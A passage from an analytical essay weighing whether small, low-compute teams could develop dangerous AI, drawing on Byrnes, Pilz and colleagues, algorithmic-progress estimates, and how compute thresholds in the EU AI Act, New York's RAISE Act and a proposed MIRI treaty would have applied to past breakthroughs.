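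Hanson also said that a winner's lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if competitors can learn what the winner did. AlexNet met both conditions. A few choices gave it a huge margin, but the team published them, and nine entries beat it the next year. The leading companies now publish much less than Krizhevsky did, so by Hanson's reasoning a lead could last longer.

Neither man foresaw very well how AI would develop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score their predictions, describes Hanson's admiration for Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down knowledge by hand so that a program could eventually learn for itself. Language models instead learned from raw text, using a fairly simple design and a lot of computing power. But the companies that built them were large, which counts against Yudkowsky. His best defense is that he was talking about AI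 that can improve itself with little human help, which nothing in the five cases could do. That defense is fair, but it also means the five cases can't support him.

### A method nobody has found yet

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case that a small group could build a dangerous system. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, doesn't expect language models to ever become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does.

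Byrnes's main evidence that a very powerful learning method exists is the brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to use roughly the same learning procedure throughout. Evolution did not prepare people for farming, computers or rockets, yet the same kind of brain invented all three. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works but agree on none of them. Byrnes takes this to mean that at least one such method has yet to be discovered.

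He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system of this kind, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do it. He puts the discovery "probably" 5 to 25 years away. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the amount of computation the brain does is a good upper limit on what such a system would need.

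At 40% of their peak speed, ten H100s do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks, or one hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. No method in the record comes close to reducing compute 100,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of at most 352-fold from a single change, switching from LSTMs to an early form of the Transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and that estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The largest gap they measured was 29-fold. Byrnes can answer that these figures compare methods people have already found, and that the brain shows there are others.

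AlexNet supports Byrnes on one point. It used a method that most of the field had dismissed, and he expects the next such method to look just as unimportant until shortly before it succeeds. But Krizhevsky trained at close to the largest scale in the field, while Byrnes's hypothetical group would have almost no resources compared with the leaders.

The best reply is a long comment below the essay. The commenter accepts that a far more powerful method may exist, but argues that somebody will have a clumsy version that needs much more computing before anyone has an efficient one. An organization with a large cluster can make the clumsy version work first. The commenter expects someone with a much bigger cluster to have a system that can do large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine an early version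 with language models, so other people would have warning.

Byrnes compares his scenario to the development of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, in which reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and going well beyond it took little more. The commenter points out that computers took many years to go from good amateur play to the top in chess and Go, and estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. AlphaGo's history fits the commenter's account better, since small groups could predict experts' moves before DeepMind's larger team beat a professional.

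Byrnes argues that progress would be slow only if something held the new method back, and he can't see what would. The commenter suggests that inefficiency could, because the first versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and removing that waste would take time. Nobody can settle this without knowing the method, and Byrnes acknowledges that his essay does not defend the one-GPU figure.

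They disagree about whether the method exists and whether its first working version would be cheap, not so much about the price of computing. Another commenter on the essay estimates the brain's lifetime computation at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what GPT-3 took to train and 60 times the figure for Byrnes's ten H100s. Even that much computation cost only about $200,000 at the time, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A small team could already afford to test a method of this kind if it had one.

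Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. That prediction looks less reliable than it did in 2025, because Claude Opus 5.5 has chosen experiments more efficiently than the best human experts tested, although it invented nothing new. If AI systems help find the next method, the companies that run the most of them have the best chance of finding it first.

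### Why large developers usually get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Byrnes with a simple model. A system's performance p depends on how much the developer spends on training, i:

p = f(i)

A given budget buys better performance every year, because chips get cheaper and methods get better. An existing level of performance therefore costs less to reach, so more people can reach it. Training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders reach higher performance than before.

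Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to encounter dangerous abilities first, and everyone else to get them later. Suppose an ability appears only above a certain level of performance, and a large company, a smaller company and a hobbyist each keep their annual spending constant. As each dollar buys more performance, the large company reaches that level first, then the smaller one, then the hobbyist. By then the large company has gained other abilities. In practice, the large company also increases its spending, which widens its lead. The delay before others catch up gives people time to prepare. For example, a company could use its better model to find flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them.

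EleutherAI's experience fits Pilz and colleagues' model well, since the public had to wait 26 months for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size. AlexNet fits badly, because in 2012 three people in Toronto had a better method than Google, which had a thousand machines. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that everyone has the same f, and when they relax this assumption, they mainly consider large companies with better chips and secret methods.

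If performance depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, a small group can win if its efficiency advantage exceeds its compute disadvantage. Judging by Stanford's rebuilding of Google's 2012 network, AlexNet's compute disadvantage was only about fourfold. A team with eight H100s for a month is now behind Grok 4 in compute by a factor of about 50,000. An upset like AlexNet's is still possible, but the team would need a far better method than its rivals and would have to keep it secret.

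The model is also less reassuring about narrow systems. Pilz and colleagues note that the first version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, at most a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends more gains almost nothing and everyone else catches up. If some step in making a pathogen has a similar ceiling, a company's lead would offer little protection. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

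Relying on large developers to go first also has a practical weakness, because they may not notice what they have built. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

### How long would it take to close the gap?

A rough projection shows how much depends on the rate at which methods improve. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 30 days do about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 10²². Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, so the gap is a factor of 50,000. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor r every year, the team can match Grok 4 after:

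years = log(50,000) / log(r)

| Source of the rate | Yearly factor r | Years to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, very small networks | 1.5 | 26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1 | 15 |
| The usual estimate for language models | 3 | 10 |
| MIRI, median for models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 4 |
| MIRI, weighted average for the same models | 60 | 2.6 |

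The usual estimate has a good deal of support. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three figures, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an earlier study by Gundlach's group, all of about three- to fourfold a year, though Byrnes questions what they measure. The estimate is also very uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed had halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Closing a 50,000-fold gap takes almost 16 halvings, so that interval alone allows from under 3 years to almost 29.

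The 26-year figure assumes a hundredfold gain in 11 years, which is slightly more than Gundlach and colleagues found for training runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A team with eight H100s would train at around 10²² FLOP, much nearer the scale in the second row, so 15 years is probably the better slow estimate. Even 15 years may be too short, because most of the gain behind that estimate came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which can't be repeated.

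The figures for fast progress come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of ability. The post ends with a more cautious forecast of about 20× progress for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. One reader objects that the results depend heavily on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. On this reading, later models could match them with much less compute even if the best methods had not improved so fast.

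If that is right, the threefold rate is a better guide to the future, but 50,000 overstates the gap because Grok 4 probably has the same problem. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model matched Grok 4 on several tests after about 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. The team with eight H100s is short of that amount by a factor of only 100, a gap that would take about four years to close at the threefold rate, though the team would then match Grok 4 only on those tests.

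All of these figures assume that the team has enough data, makes no expensive mistakes and can read about improvements as they happen. They cover one successful training run and none of the experiments before it. They also assume that the team's hardware stays the same. If its budget bought 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, the rate Barnett uses, an estimate of ten years would fall to eight.

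A new method could shorten the wait much more. If it cut the compute needed a hundredfold at once, it would save about four years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. AI systems that do research could also speed things up. If they doubled the pace of progress, so that the compute needed fell ninefold a year instead of threefold, the team would match Grok 4 in about five years. But the large developers would usually get the same improvements. A new method would change who leads only if the small group alone had it, or if it worked so well with little compute that adding more hardly helped.

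Closing the gap in this sense only means matching a system from 2025. Even if the leaders never bought another chip, in ten years they would still have 50,000 times the team's compute, and they could use the same new methods. If their training runs grew fivefold a year for three more years, the factor would be over six million. That lead should greatly ease the fear that a small group could overpower everyone else, but it is much less reassuring about weapons, where a fixed level of skill may be enough.

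For weapons, copying an existing model is also quicker than training a new one. A group that trains its own model has to wait years to match today's leaders, while Epoch AI expects most of the leading models' abilities to be widely available within about a year. If one of those abilities is dangerous, the decision to release a model's weights will probably matter much sooner than anything a small team can train from scratch.

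### What legal limits would have covered

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which developers to watch. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. In New York, a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have further duties, including publishing safety protocols. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

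The international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is far stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Distance below the EU line | Under MIRI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
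| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 20 million times | No approval needed |
| Transformer | Up to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | At least 400,000 times | No approval needed |
| First GPT | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 125,000 times | No approval needed |
| Latent diffusion | 1 × 10²¹ | 10,000 times | No approval needed |
| Stable Diffusion | 5 × 10²² | 200 times | Approval and monitoring |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | 175 times | Approval and monitoring |

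The table leaves out GANs, but Goodfellow's two-minute test would have fallen far below all of these thresholds. The laws in force or about to take effect would not have covered any of the cases. Google's 2017 revenue was far more than $500 million, but New York's revenue test applies only to developers that have already exceeded the compute threshold. The Transformer used less than one four-millionth of that amount of compute.

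These laws therefore place no burden on small teams, and they were never meant to identify such teams. They suit cases where a large developer scales up someone else's method. The first model over 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. That is still few enough to monitor, although outsiders often have to guess which models exceed the threshold. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, several developers had published too little for it to estimate their models' training compute directly.

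The American rules have gaps affecting the other two routes. New York's law does not count companies that only use, host or build on other people's models as frontier developers, so it would not cover a group that adapts a released model for a harmful purpose. The law also covers only foundation models, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A narrow tool for designing proteins would probably fall outside that definition, however much compute it took to train.

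The revenue test creates another gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares California's law with an earlier version of New York's, which covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute. Lawmakers then replaced that threshold with a revenue test identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A startup with billions from investors and no revenue could now train one of the largest models in the world and avoid the heavier duties.

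MIRI's limits would have covered the two public systems, both of which also used more chips than the limits allow. Stable Diffusion's 256 A100s were equal to about 80 H100s, and GPT-NeoX-20B's 96 to about 30. The two people who trained GPT-J would have needed approval as well. Unpaid volunteers might have found an approval process hard to manage, but it would not necessarily have stopped them. The ban above 10²⁴ FLOP would do more damage now. Scher and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, are only slightly over the limit. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model is right at the limit. The developers that publish most about how they train large models would have to stop at that scale.

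The four method and demonstration cases in the table would have fallen below MIRI's proposed compute limits and gone unnoticed. Barnett, who co-wrote the proposal, had already found that strict compute limits would still leave about half of recent techniques within reach. The proposal therefore also restricts research that advances AI toward superintelligence, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this.

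Of the possible controls, restricting small-scale research would harm science the most. A regulator in 2017 who wanted to slow the development of language models would have had to stop the Transformer, a machine translation project. In 2014 the regulator would have had to know that an hour's work in a student's home was more important than Maxout. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to control people who play with toy models and publish the results that he calls discussing it a waste of time. He recalls that the United States once put export restrictions on an algorithm, but the restrictions failed to stop it from spreading and the courts struck them down.

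However, there is a case for restricting research and compute together. Many past methods saved more compute at larger scales, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats as moderate evidence that limiting research alone would not work. Developers who kept adding compute would keep getting more out of their existing methods. Limiting compute would remove part of that gain and make new methods of this kind harder to discover.

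Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP system with 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years, and with 10²² after a little over eight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lowering it each year would keep the same level of ability under control, but each reduction would subject more universities and small companies to the rules.

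Even that would not cover the group Byrnes worries about. Its ten H100s are below MIRI's limit of 16, and two weeks of training on them would use half the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring would begin. To stop such a group, a government would have to know what it was working on. Lowering the limits enough to cover the group would also cover ordinary academic work, since the best-equipped researchers in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use 8 to 16 GPUs for days at a time.
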